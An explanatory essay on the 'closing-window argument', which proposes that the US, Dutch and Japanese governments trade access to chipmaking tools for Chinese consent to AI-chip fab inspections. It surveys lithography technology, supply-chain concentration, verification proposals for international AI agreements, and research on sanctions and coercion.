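# The closing-window argument: using allied chipmaking-tool monopolies to secure chip inspections

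## Chipmaking tools, their makers and the two ways to verify chip production

The closing-window argument concerns how governments might limit advanced artificial intelligence by international agreement. The largest AI systems run on specialised chips, which factories cannot yet make in quantity without machines from a handful of companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. China buys many of these machines but cannot buy the best ones, and it is trying to build its own. Proponents of the argument want the three allied governments to use this advantage while they have it, by offering China tools, or relief from restrictions on tools, if it lets inspectors into its chip factories. Some critics doubt that a state under this sort of pressure ever gives real consent. Others think the allies would gain more by withholding the tools than by trading them.

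Much of the dispute turns on industrial facts: which machines have no substitute, and how long a buyer can run them without the seller.

### From wafer to chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a factory called a fab. *Annual Report 2025* from ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, describes how a fab makes a single layer. One tool deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, to print the pattern in the resist. After the resist is baked and developed, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material. The fab may also fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties. It then strips the resist and begins the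 next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The fab takes measurements along the way because a line printed slightly out of place can ruin the chip.

Five companies make most of the equipment. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85 percent. ASML leads in lithography. Applied Materials, an American firm, sells tools for most of the other steps. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and competes with Tokyo Electron of Japan in all three. Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat and develop the resist. KLA, the third American firm, makes the instruments that measure wafers and look for defects. The committee wants far tighter export controls, but its description of the industry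 does not depend on that view.

### EUV and immersion DUV

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest printable feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light. k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune in the process.

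The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The immersion version keeps a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, but the standard model has an aperture of only 0.33. Its wavelength is 14 times shorter than that of an immersion DUV machine and its aperture is four times smaller, so at equal k₁ it prints features about three and a half times finer.

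But EUV machines are complex and expensive. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors instead of lenses, and it makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives these details and reports that each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

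A fab without EUV can still print advanced chips by multi-patterning, in which an older immersion machine prints a dense pattern in two, three or four exposures, each adding lines between those already printed. A "7 nm" chip (the number names a generation of technology, not a measurement of the chip) needs more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of these are for layers so fine that the immersion machine needs double or quadruple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs therefore use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, does with EUV.

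Machine time is the smaller part of the cost. Doubling or quadrupling the exposures on a dozen layers adds 12 to 36 exposures, each of which needs its own etching and can be misaligned, and the losses multiply. If every added pass spoiled one chip in a hundred, thirty passes would leave 74 percent of the chips that a single-exposure process would yield. Real losses appear worse. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses immersion machines for its 5 nm process. The American Enterprise Institute report cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent.

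The line between what EUV and immersion can do is therefore more economic than physical, and it has moved. Khan (2021) wrote in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that mass production at 5 nm required EUV. That still holds for a company that has to make a profit, but a state willing to throw away four chips in five can produce at 5 nm with immersion.

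### Parts, chemicals and service

ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers to build its machines, and a few of them have no replacement. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would effectively be unable to do business. Trumpf, also German, makes the amplifiers for the laser that hits the tin. Cymer, in California, makes light sources, and American parts like these give the US government a claim to regulate a Dutch machine.

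The fab also needs a steady supply of materials. Japanese companies dominate the market for the most advanced photoresists, and Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu. Two more Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, supply most EUV mask blanks, the coated plates into which mask makers write the pattern. Khan compares photoresist to a printer's ink cartridge because a fab uses it up, so an embargo on photoresist would disrupt production sooner than one on machines.

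An installed machine is somewhere between the two. It needs specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute report, and ASML's own engineers often do the work on site in China. It also needs software. ASML describes its systems as a hybrid of hardware and software that could not print the finest features without the control programs it writes. Maintenance and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's revenue that year, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a news report on the company's results.

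There is little evidence on how fast a fab would decline if engineers stopped coming to service its tools. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold over the last thirty years are still in use, but they had support. Khan's answer, which he called speculative, was that China might fail to repair its imported equipment, though the equipment could take years to fall into disrepair. American law already forbids Americans to service tools in restricted Chinese fabs that make advanced chips unless they have a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP found no ally with a comparable ban on all tools and services. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would close that gap for the most important machines.

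### A monopoly and a shared lead

Writers on this subject often speak of an allied "monopoly" on chipmaking tools, a term that is accurate for EUV but not for etching and deposition. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with one another in those two areas, where the allies have a lead shared by several firms.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use to measure market concentration, adds up the squares of the market shares. A single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores leading-edge lithography at the full 10,000, which is true almost by definition because it has one seller. In the equipment market as a whole, Akimitsu gives five firms about 70 percent, less than the House committee's figure. Even if they held 80 to 85 percent, an equal split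 among the five would score below 1,500. That low score somewhat overstates buyers' choice, because it groups together tools that cannot replace one another, such as etching machines and measuring instruments.

Immersion DUV falls in between. ASML ships about 90 percent of the machines, but Nikon of Japan makes them too.

The distinction determines how many governments have to agree. The Netherlands can stop EUV sales by itself, but it needs Japan's cooperation to stop sales of immersion machines. The United States needs Japan's cooperation to stop sales of etching tools, because otherwise Tokyo Electron can take the orders that Lam and Applied Materials turn down. Khan warned that broad American controls without the allies would mainly damage American firms. He also judged that China's best prospects lay outside lithography, so the shared lead will probably disappear first.

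The main controls date from 2019 to 2023. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, and it has barred them since. In October 2022 the United States restricted tools and American support for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, defined for processors as 16/14 nm and below. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal understanding in Washington in January 2023, and later that year Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing rules. The Dutch rules covered the more advanced immersion machines.

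### Verification through suppliers and verification by consent

Chip verification means checking, for an international agreement, how many AI chips the world's fabs make, where the chips go and, in some proposals, what their owners use them for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the measures that apply at the fab: watching for new construction, restricting equipment and materials, inspecting on site, and using satellite or electricity monitoring to confirm that a closed fab stays closed. Outsiders can watch for construction and restrict equipment without the country's permission, but inspectors need permission to enter a fab.

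Supplier-based verification follows production through the companies that sell the tools, parts and services, so it depends on permission from those companies and their governments. It works because there are so few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, one maker of EUV machines, and one company, TSMC, that fabricates almost all advanced logic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that fewer than twenty facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and thought that tracking components such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years.

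Fedasiuk and Torres used sales records to estimate China's lithography capacity without visiting the country. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines in 2024. If 70 percent went to Chinese buyers, that makes about 90 machines. One machine exposing 275 wafers an hour, day and night, makes about 2.4 million passes a year, and from this they estimate a capacity of several million 7 nm-class wafers. That figure is an upper limit, because a fab's yield and its choice of which chips to make can't be determined from sales records. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would actually produce in 2025 ranged from 200,000 (the US government's upper limit) to 800,000, partly because analysts disagreed about its stockpiles of foreign components.

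Consent-based inspection fills that gap. Inspectors inside a fab could count wafers, check that it prints only authorised designs, and see every tool on the floor, whoever built it. But they need the host state's agreement, and the host decides how much they see. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let monitors weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile plant but kept them out of the plant itself, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

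Domestic toolmaking affects the two methods very differently. Once a country builds its own lithography machines, ASML's order book no longer lists every machine there, so analysts can no longer use it to calculate an upper limit on the country's chip production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of every scheme that relies on concentrated manufacturing, and concludes that such schemes will work only for a limited time. Supplier tracking can fail in other ways too. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems on fewer or weaker chips, an agreement has to cover smaller quantities of hardware, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that hidden fabs will become feasible as that quantity falls. A ban on servicing would also leave suppliers knowing less about their machines, since the engineers who maintain a machine know where it is and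 whether it is running.

Inspection by consent can continue after the monopoly ends, because inspectors can count Chinese machines as easily as Dutch ones. But any inspection regime needs an agreed first count of tools and fabs, and the host's declaration is far easier to check while foreign suppliers have records of nearly everything they delivered.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers both kinds of failure in its survey of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. He rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal of international verification as reversible. The ratings are his judgement and he offers no measurements to support them, but the reasoning is easy to follow, because a government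 can change its mind about inspectors, while a toolmaking industry remains once it exists.

The two methods can also be combined in a contract of sale. In 2021, Khan considered whether Chinese buyers might move tools licensed for older chips into advanced fabs. He rated the risk as low because he knew of no precedent in China, but suggested that exporting countries could require inspection as an extra safeguard. Inspection would then be a condition of buying the tool, which a buyer has reason to accept as long as it cannot get an equivalent at home.

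## The case for trading the monopoly for inspections before it ends

Khan suggested requiring buyers of individual machines to admit inspectors. The closing-window argument applies the same condition to a whole industry and adds a deadline.

1. A few companies in allied countries make the tools that advanced chip factories need.
2. Because the companies are so few, outsiders can estimate how many chips a country is able to make, and the companies' home governments hold something that China wants.
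3. Both advantages shrink as China replaces foreign tools with its own.
4. Inspectors inside a fab can count chips and machines no matter who built the machines.
5. The allied governments should therefore offer tools in return for inspections while China still wants the tools.

The first four claims are factual and the last is advice, so a reader can accept the facts without the advice. Several researchers whose work supports the argument take roughly that position. The argument also assumes that China would accept the offer and keep admitting inspectors once it had its own tools.

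### What a concentrated supply makes possible

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory explain why outsiders can track concentrated production. They split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They would follow each new chip from the fab through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Members of the agreement would refuse to transfer chips to anyone outside it, and any fab that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

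The power to halt production is the fallback if tracking fails. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would work because the world has only a handful of the necessary plants. TSMC dominates even the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory, and no other company matches its scale or yield. A country also couldn't get around a halt by building a secret fab, because a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. They expect this to stay true for some years.

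The analysis is purely technical and leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which is a serious omission for the halt. The United States can close a fab in Arizona, but it can close one in Shanghai only if Beijing agrees or the fab cannot run without foreign parts and service. For Chinese fabs, the fallback therefore depends on either Beijing's consent or the allied tool monopoly.

The claim about bargaining power has less support than the claim about visibility, partly because writers use the word "leverage" for different things. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* uses it for the power to prevent dangerous work by withholding the hardware. Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, uses it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* for the power to set design rules. Governments that host the chip designers and the leading fabs can require,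 for example, that every new chip carry a meter that counts its operations. The power to get China to open its own fabs to inspectors is a third kind, and a government could have plenty of the other two without it.

### Whether the advantage is shrinking

Ansari makes the most direct case that the window is closing, under the heading "The Concentration Dependency". The section argues that all governance through hardware depends on how concentrated the chip industry is, and that nobody controls this. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced logic chips, and China was investing heavily to end its dependence on them. Ansari guesses that the window will close between about 2032 and 2036, which is barely enough time to develop and install the chip-level devices that a treaty would need.

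The experts Ansari cites disagree about how far China has come. One puts it generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, while another reports Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a fab can make a good chip on an inferior machine if it accepts enough waste. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let technology through. If the model is right, allied policy partly determines how fast the window closes. But its result depends on its assumptions about how the rival responds.

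The window Barnett describes covers much more than chipmaking tools, although his title makes him an obvious source to cite for the deadline. He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI. Three concern hardware: losing track of existing chips, losing track of new production, and developers defeating the monitors on their chips. Four, such as algorithms that need fewer chips, would make limits on training less effective. Three more concern the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The remaining five are political, including public dependence on AI and states' refusal to accept verification.

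On whether the window is closing, Barnett points to the spread of AI chips around the world, methods for training one model across many small sites, the automation of AI research, and the growing abilities of the models themselves, but not to Chinese toolmaking. He thinks keeping new production trackable is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and he notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. His paper is good evidence that governments could lose their options, but only weak evidence that the tool monopoly is about to end.

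*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty text published in November 2025, states in half a sentence that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes. It doesn't estimate how fast. It is also not an independent source, since Barnett co-wrote both it and *Technical Requirements*, and its other three authors are from his institute.

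Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge disagrees about the deadline. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he expected the concentration to last for the foreseeable future because it had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build. He noted that several companies in the chain earn the high margins of a near-monopoly, which competitors had tried and failed to capture. He put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". He wrote that in September 2024, and China has invested for two more years since then.

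The case for trading now depends on the monopoly declining faster than Belfield suggests, because otherwise the allies don't need to hurry. It also depends on substitution not being so far along that they have little left to trade.

### Inspection without a monopoly

The claim that inspections can work without a monopoly is the least controversial of the four, because what inspectors do in a fab doesn't depend on who built its lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart describe inspections that would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check the fab's capacity and output, and to confirm that its chips carry any monitoring devices the agreement requires.

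Inspections also need little new technology. Ansari sorts twenty governance mechanisms by readiness and places physical inspection among those that governments could use today, whereas on-chip meters still need years of research. Fab inspections would need some further study, according to work by Wasil and colleagues that Ansari cites, but nothing fundamentally new. This supports trading, because Ansari urges speed on the grounds that some devices may arrive too late, and a government that wanted inspectors in fabs would not have to wait for those devices.

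Inspection needs the fabs to be few, and Barnett values a concentrated supply chain partly because it leaves fewer places to watch. But the end of ASML's monopoly would not by itself increase the number of sites to inspect. China could build all its own tools and still run them in a small number of very large plants, as most of the industry does to keep costs down.

The most relevant part of Barnett's paper to the trade is his rating of how reversible each loss would be. He rates five of his fifteen pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult (including lost tracking of new production) and four as reversible (including refusal of verification). He also marks lost tracking and refusal as making each other worse. Suppliers and inspectors each give outsiders a way to monitor a country's production, so losing one does more harm when the other is also unavailable.

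These ratings support waiting at least as well as they support a quick trade. Someone who wants to trade can argue that the allies should use the ability to track to get something in return before it is lost. But if lost tracking is hard to restore and a refusal is easy to reverse, the cautious course is to protect the tracking and wait for Beijing to change its mind. Beijing could also withdraw its consent after a trade, when the allies could not easily take back the machines they had handed over.

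Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might do so if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. He cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Neither side agreed to those inspections in exchange for machine tools. The closing-window argument, by contrast, relies partly on access to chipmaking tools, rather than on shared fear alone, to win consent.

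### Designs that come close to a trade

Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a governance asset and wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep it concentrated. At a minimum, he writes, governments should let the equipment spread only to jurisdictions that are likely to comply with a future verification regime. This resembles a bargain, but the buyer promises nothing, and the seller decides whether to deliver by predicting how the buyer will behave. Ansari instead recommends funding research so that the chip-level devices are ready in time.

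Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include export controls on fab equipment and three include inspections of fabs, but none includes both. A plan to exchange tools for inspections would need both, so this is some evidence that such plans are rare, though the sample is small and the categories are coarse.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use access to chips as the main incentive for compliance. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and audits their material. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that a new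 international AI agency had found compliant with its rules on training advanced systems. A state found noncompliant could qualify later by changing its conduct.

He would build the agreement in stages. Members would start with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. He thinks the registry could work with reports from as few as six companies. Members would then record who is responsible for every chip as it changes hands, with random audits of suppliers from fabs to data centres. Later they would require security features on the chips, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage.

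Belfield presented this as an improvement for China. He described existing controls as cutting off all access to advanced chips, whereas his agreement would offer a path to loosening them if China could give verifiable assurances. That is close to the closing-window bargain. But he doubted that China would be in the agency, citing general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. He thought a club of American allies was more likely. He also saw no need for policymakers to commit soon, because he thought tightening the controls preserved the option of using them for this purpose later.

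Chips are also better than lithography machines as something to offer in exchange for inspections. Belfield points out that chips go out of date too fast to be worth stockpiling, so a buyer has to keep buying them. If the buyer throws out the inspectors, the seller can stop selling, and the buyer will start to feel the loss within a few years. A lithography machine can work for decades, so once it is installed, the seller can withhold only service, parts and the next machine.

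The draft agreement by Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues is probably the published design closest to a trade that includes tools. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which could admit other members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body would do the monitoring, and any fab it could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of AI chips among members would be presumed approved, while sales of chips or tools to non-members would be presumed denied.

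Sales of tools for making AI chips would face stricter rules than sales of the chips themselves, even between members. Each sale would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab produces chips for many more, and they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips so that no member could accumulate the capacity for a quick breakout.

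They describe the right to make and own AI chips without a hostile response from other states as a "positive incentive to join". Part of this incentive is relief from a threat, since states outside the agreement could face sanctions or worse. The incentive is weakest for chipmaking tools, because China would get a presumption in favour of buying chips but could buy an EUV machine only if the United States voted for the sale.

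The rule on tools covers sales "within or between" members. Read literally, "within" would let Washington veto the sale of a Chinese-built lithography machine to a Chinese fab making AI chips, just as Beijing could veto a sale by ASML to such a fab in the United States. If both sides obeyed the rule, replacing foreign tools with Chinese ones would no longer weaken anyone's oversight, because every new machine would go through the Council. China would also have to let its main rival vote on its industrial policy, and the draft does not offer tools in exchange for that concession. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such terms, and they expect both to sign only once they fear superintelligence.

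To turn this draft into the closing-window bargain, negotiators would have to change its rule on tools and promise China specified machines, parts or service in return for specified access to its fabs. That would give China more reason to join, but it would also bring back the danger that the stricter rule is meant to prevent.

### What delay costs

The deadline covers two separate losses, which may arrive years apart.

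One reason to trade early is that the allies will have less to offer later. How much a buyer will concede for a foreign machine depends on the best domestic alternative and on how much the buyer minds depending on foreigners. Reluctance to depend on foreigners can cut the value of an offer well before the domestic product is as good. After the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) inferred that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing, which had itself been restricting imports of American chips. It attributed this to a drive for self-reliance, strongest where Chinese alternatives already existed, even inferior ones. One summit agenda is slim evidence, and it concerns chips rather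 than chipmaking tools. No Chinese company sells an EUV machine, so an offer of EUV may have kept more of its value.

Waiting would also make the baseline harder to verify. Inspectors could check much of China's first declaration against foreign sales records today, but those records do not cover machines that Chinese companies build and deliver before the agreement starts.

The inspectors' first count matters more than later ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracks all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. The same reasoning applies to tools. Inspectors can record each new machine when it reaches the fab, so the hard part is accounting for machines delivered earlier.

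Nobody kept a register of AI chips from the start, so their ownership is now only partly known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could match 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. For about 1.1 million more, it knew only that they were in Chinese hands. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. All of these chips came from a highly concentrated supply chain. A monopoly makes good records possible, but the sellers still have to keep and share them.

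A made-up example shows why the two losses can come at different times. Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign lithography machines and starts buying 100 equally good domestic ones a year instead. An offer of more foreign machines gives little leverage from the first year. The records lose coverage much more slowly, and after five years they still cover 1,000 of the country's 1,500 machines, or two thirds. In late negotiations, the records might therefore still be a fairly good baseline, but an offer of new tools would no longer be enough to get access to it. The main things left to offer would be spare parts and service for the old machines.

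Two thirds may still be too little. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number and not just their share of the total. The number matters for lithography machines too, because even a few can process many wafers. By the American Enterprise Institute's figures, a machine running day and night makes about 2.4 million passes a year, and a 7 nm wafer needs roughly 100 passes, so ten uncounted machines could process up to 240,000 wafers a year.

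But those ten machines would be useless without the rest of a fab around them, and a secret fab is much harder to hide than a room full of chips. They would more likely be hidden in a declared fab that claims to make only older chips, where an inspector with the right to walk the floor could find them. The loss of foreign records would therefore make the first count slower and more intrusive, and China would have to agree to a wider search than it would have to today.

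## The case that denial cannot be turned into consent

Trading tools for inspections requires China's agreement, and China would agree only if it expected the tools to keep coming after inspectors arrived. Critics think the present controls give it little reason to expect that. Their case rests mostly on research into sanctions and military threats. That research was about nuclear programmes and trade embargoes, so applying it to lithography machines takes some care. A few of its findings also favour the proponents.

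### Keeping a lead and striking a bargain

A government may withhold goods because it wants another state to go without them, or because it wants that state to do something to get them back. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) treats only the second as economic coercion, which he defines as disrupting trade unless the target meets a stated political demand. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, keeps this distinction in the slides for a 2026 seminar, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, where the first entry under "strategic denial" is "No demands".

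The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in *Arms and Influence* (1966) between deterring a state from acting and compelling it to act. Getting China to open its fabs to inspectors would mean compelling it. Schelling held that pain can coerce only if the target can avoid it by giving in, and Reid Pauly builds a theory on that condition in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). A restriction that stays in place whatever the target does may weaken the target, but gives it no reason to change its behavior.

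American chip policy looks like denial. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech given three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Sullivan (2022) abandoned the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The sliding scale let Washington release older tools as its own industry advanced, but under the new aim any sale that narrows the gap is a loss, whatever the buyer does in return. Sullivan also called export controls a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, but his example was Russia, and the benefit he described was damage to its army. He did not name anything China could do to have the controls relaxed.

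Proponents can answer that a later government could use controls adopted to protect a lead to force a deal instead. EUV machines would be just as scarce in China for either purpose, and that government could offer them in return for inspections. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends tighter controls on chipmaking tools partly to gain "more time and leverage" for managing the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends government research on verification. Sullivan himself later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration had competed hard while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

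But Beijing cannot tell from the controls alone whether Washington is building leverage or just trying to stay ahead, because both aims lead to tighter rules. Diplomacy to prevent a war also does not amount to an offer to relax those rules. And a government that wanted the largest possible lead would refuse to trade tools for inspections, since each EUV machine China bought would shrink that lead. The closing-window argument therefore requires Washington to change its policy before Beijing makes any concession.

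### Why a target may refuse a bargain it would like

Even if Washington stated its terms, the target might still refuse. Different counts put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, which is low for so powerful a country. The usual explanation is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or the pain bearable. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), by Pauly of Brown University, adds that the target may believe the threat but expect to be punished even if it complies.

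The target weighs how much more it would suffer by refusing than by giving in. More frightening threats may not widen that difference. For example, a government that persuades its legislature and a dozen allies to join its sanctions makes refusal more painful, but it also makes the sanctions harder to lift if the target gives in. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

The problem arises partly because powerful states usually want several things at once. Pauly argues that South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected the sanctions to continue over apartheid even if they signed. The United States has complaints about Chinese trade practices, cyber espionage and human rights, and any of these could become a reason to withhold tools even after inspectors had found nothing wrong.

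Several governments would also have to keep the promise, and they have not always agreed on the controls. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about the restrictions on immersion machines. Four months after the Dutch issued rules in June 2023, the United States claimed authority over ASML's less advanced immersion models too, if they were going to fabs that made advanced chips. The Dutch adopted matching rules in September 2024. A Dutch promise to sell China a machine is therefore worth little unless the United States allows the sale.

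American policy has not been steady either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises President Trump for scrapping his predecessor's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and relaxing the controls on some Nvidia processors while Congress pushed to tighten them. It also faults both administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. Its main objection is that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers move them and developers find ways to need fewer of them. The paper doesn't discuss chipmaking tools or the assurance problem, but a Chinese negotiator who had watched those reversals would wonder how long an agreed schedule of tool deliveries would last.

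Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that a state that complies with inspections may reveal something that leads the other side to demand more. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but it disclosed only what it thought its opponents already knew. By the end of the decade Saddam Hussein had concluded that nothing he did would lift the embargo, and he told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Inspectors in a Chinese fab would see which foreign parts the plant depended on most and which workarounds had succeeded, and officials drafting the next round of export controls would want that information.

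The closest case to a supply monopoly in Pauly's book is American oil, which made up about 80 percent of Japan's supply when the United States restricted it in 1941. Japan offered significant concessions in late August, and President Roosevelt answered with two further conditions. Japan offered more, but the talks ended. Roosevelt reopened them in November and then added ten demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision, but the episode shows that a state can depend heavily on one supplier and still refuse to give in.

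China differs from most of Pauly's targets, though. His four main cases are South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which could do much if a superpower broke its word. He suggests that the dilemma may be worse when one state dominates the world and no rival can check it. China's ability to retaliate gives it some protection against being cheated, which makes an American promise easier to accept but also makes China harder to threaten.

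### Staged relief

Proponents can take much of their reply from Pauly himself. In the book's final chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, he advises governments to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that they can lift one punishment while the other disputes continue. He also wants sanctions to have expiry dates and presidents to be able to waive them without a new law.

The allies could license spare parts and servicing for a named fab for as long as inspectors had access to it, without tying the licence to any other dispute. They could begin with one fab and a few months' supply of parts, so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. If the controls had an expiry date, politicians would not have to vote to lift them, which would look like rewarding Beijing.

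The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gives this reply some support. The Obama administration separated the sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme from those over its missiles and foreign policy, and secured a law that limited Congress's power to block relief. This careful drafting helped win Iran's consent to limits on its programme and closer inspection, but it did not stop the United States from reimposing the sanctions in 2018 under another president.

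Staging also has to overcome a difference between threats and existing restrictions. A government can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of relief it has to lift a restriction already in force. Pauly expects promises of relief to be harder to believe, and the US Treasury's record supports this. From 2009 to 2019, its sanctions office added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed.

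Another of his remedies fits the closing-window argument well. He finds that targets concede more readily once they learn how much the other side already knows. Before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, British and American officials showed it intelligence from the smuggling network that had supplied it. The allies could likewise show China their sales and service records before asking it to declare its tools. China would reveal little by confirming a list the allies already had. This favours an early deal, while foreign records still cover most of China's machines.

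But it helps only with the foreign machines. Inspectors would also need to see Chinese-built tools, and a full declaration of those would give the allies new information. China might reasonably fear that the allies would use it to design the next set of export controls. Negotiators could forbid inspectors to share the information with export-control officials, but Beijing could not check that they obeyed.

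### Concessions to a lasting rival

Drezner argues that a target may refuse to concede even if it trusts that relief will come, because conceding would leave it weaker in the next dispute. It may lose something material, and other states may conclude that it gives in under pressure. Rivals worry about this more than allies do because they expect more serious disputes. As a result, governments gain the least from sanctions against the states they are keenest to sanction.

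His predictions depend on how much conflict the two states expect and how much more a breakdown in trade would cost the target than it would cost the government applying pressure.

| Gap in costs | Little conflict expected | Much conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

The book opens with two contrasting cases. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it would not leave Kuwait. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close ally, until it froze new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel did so only after voters had replaced the government that refused, which could hardly happen in China. Statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) strongly supported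 the general pattern. Drezner's more recent *How not to sanction* found that the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran from 2018 had crippling costs but produced no observable concessions.

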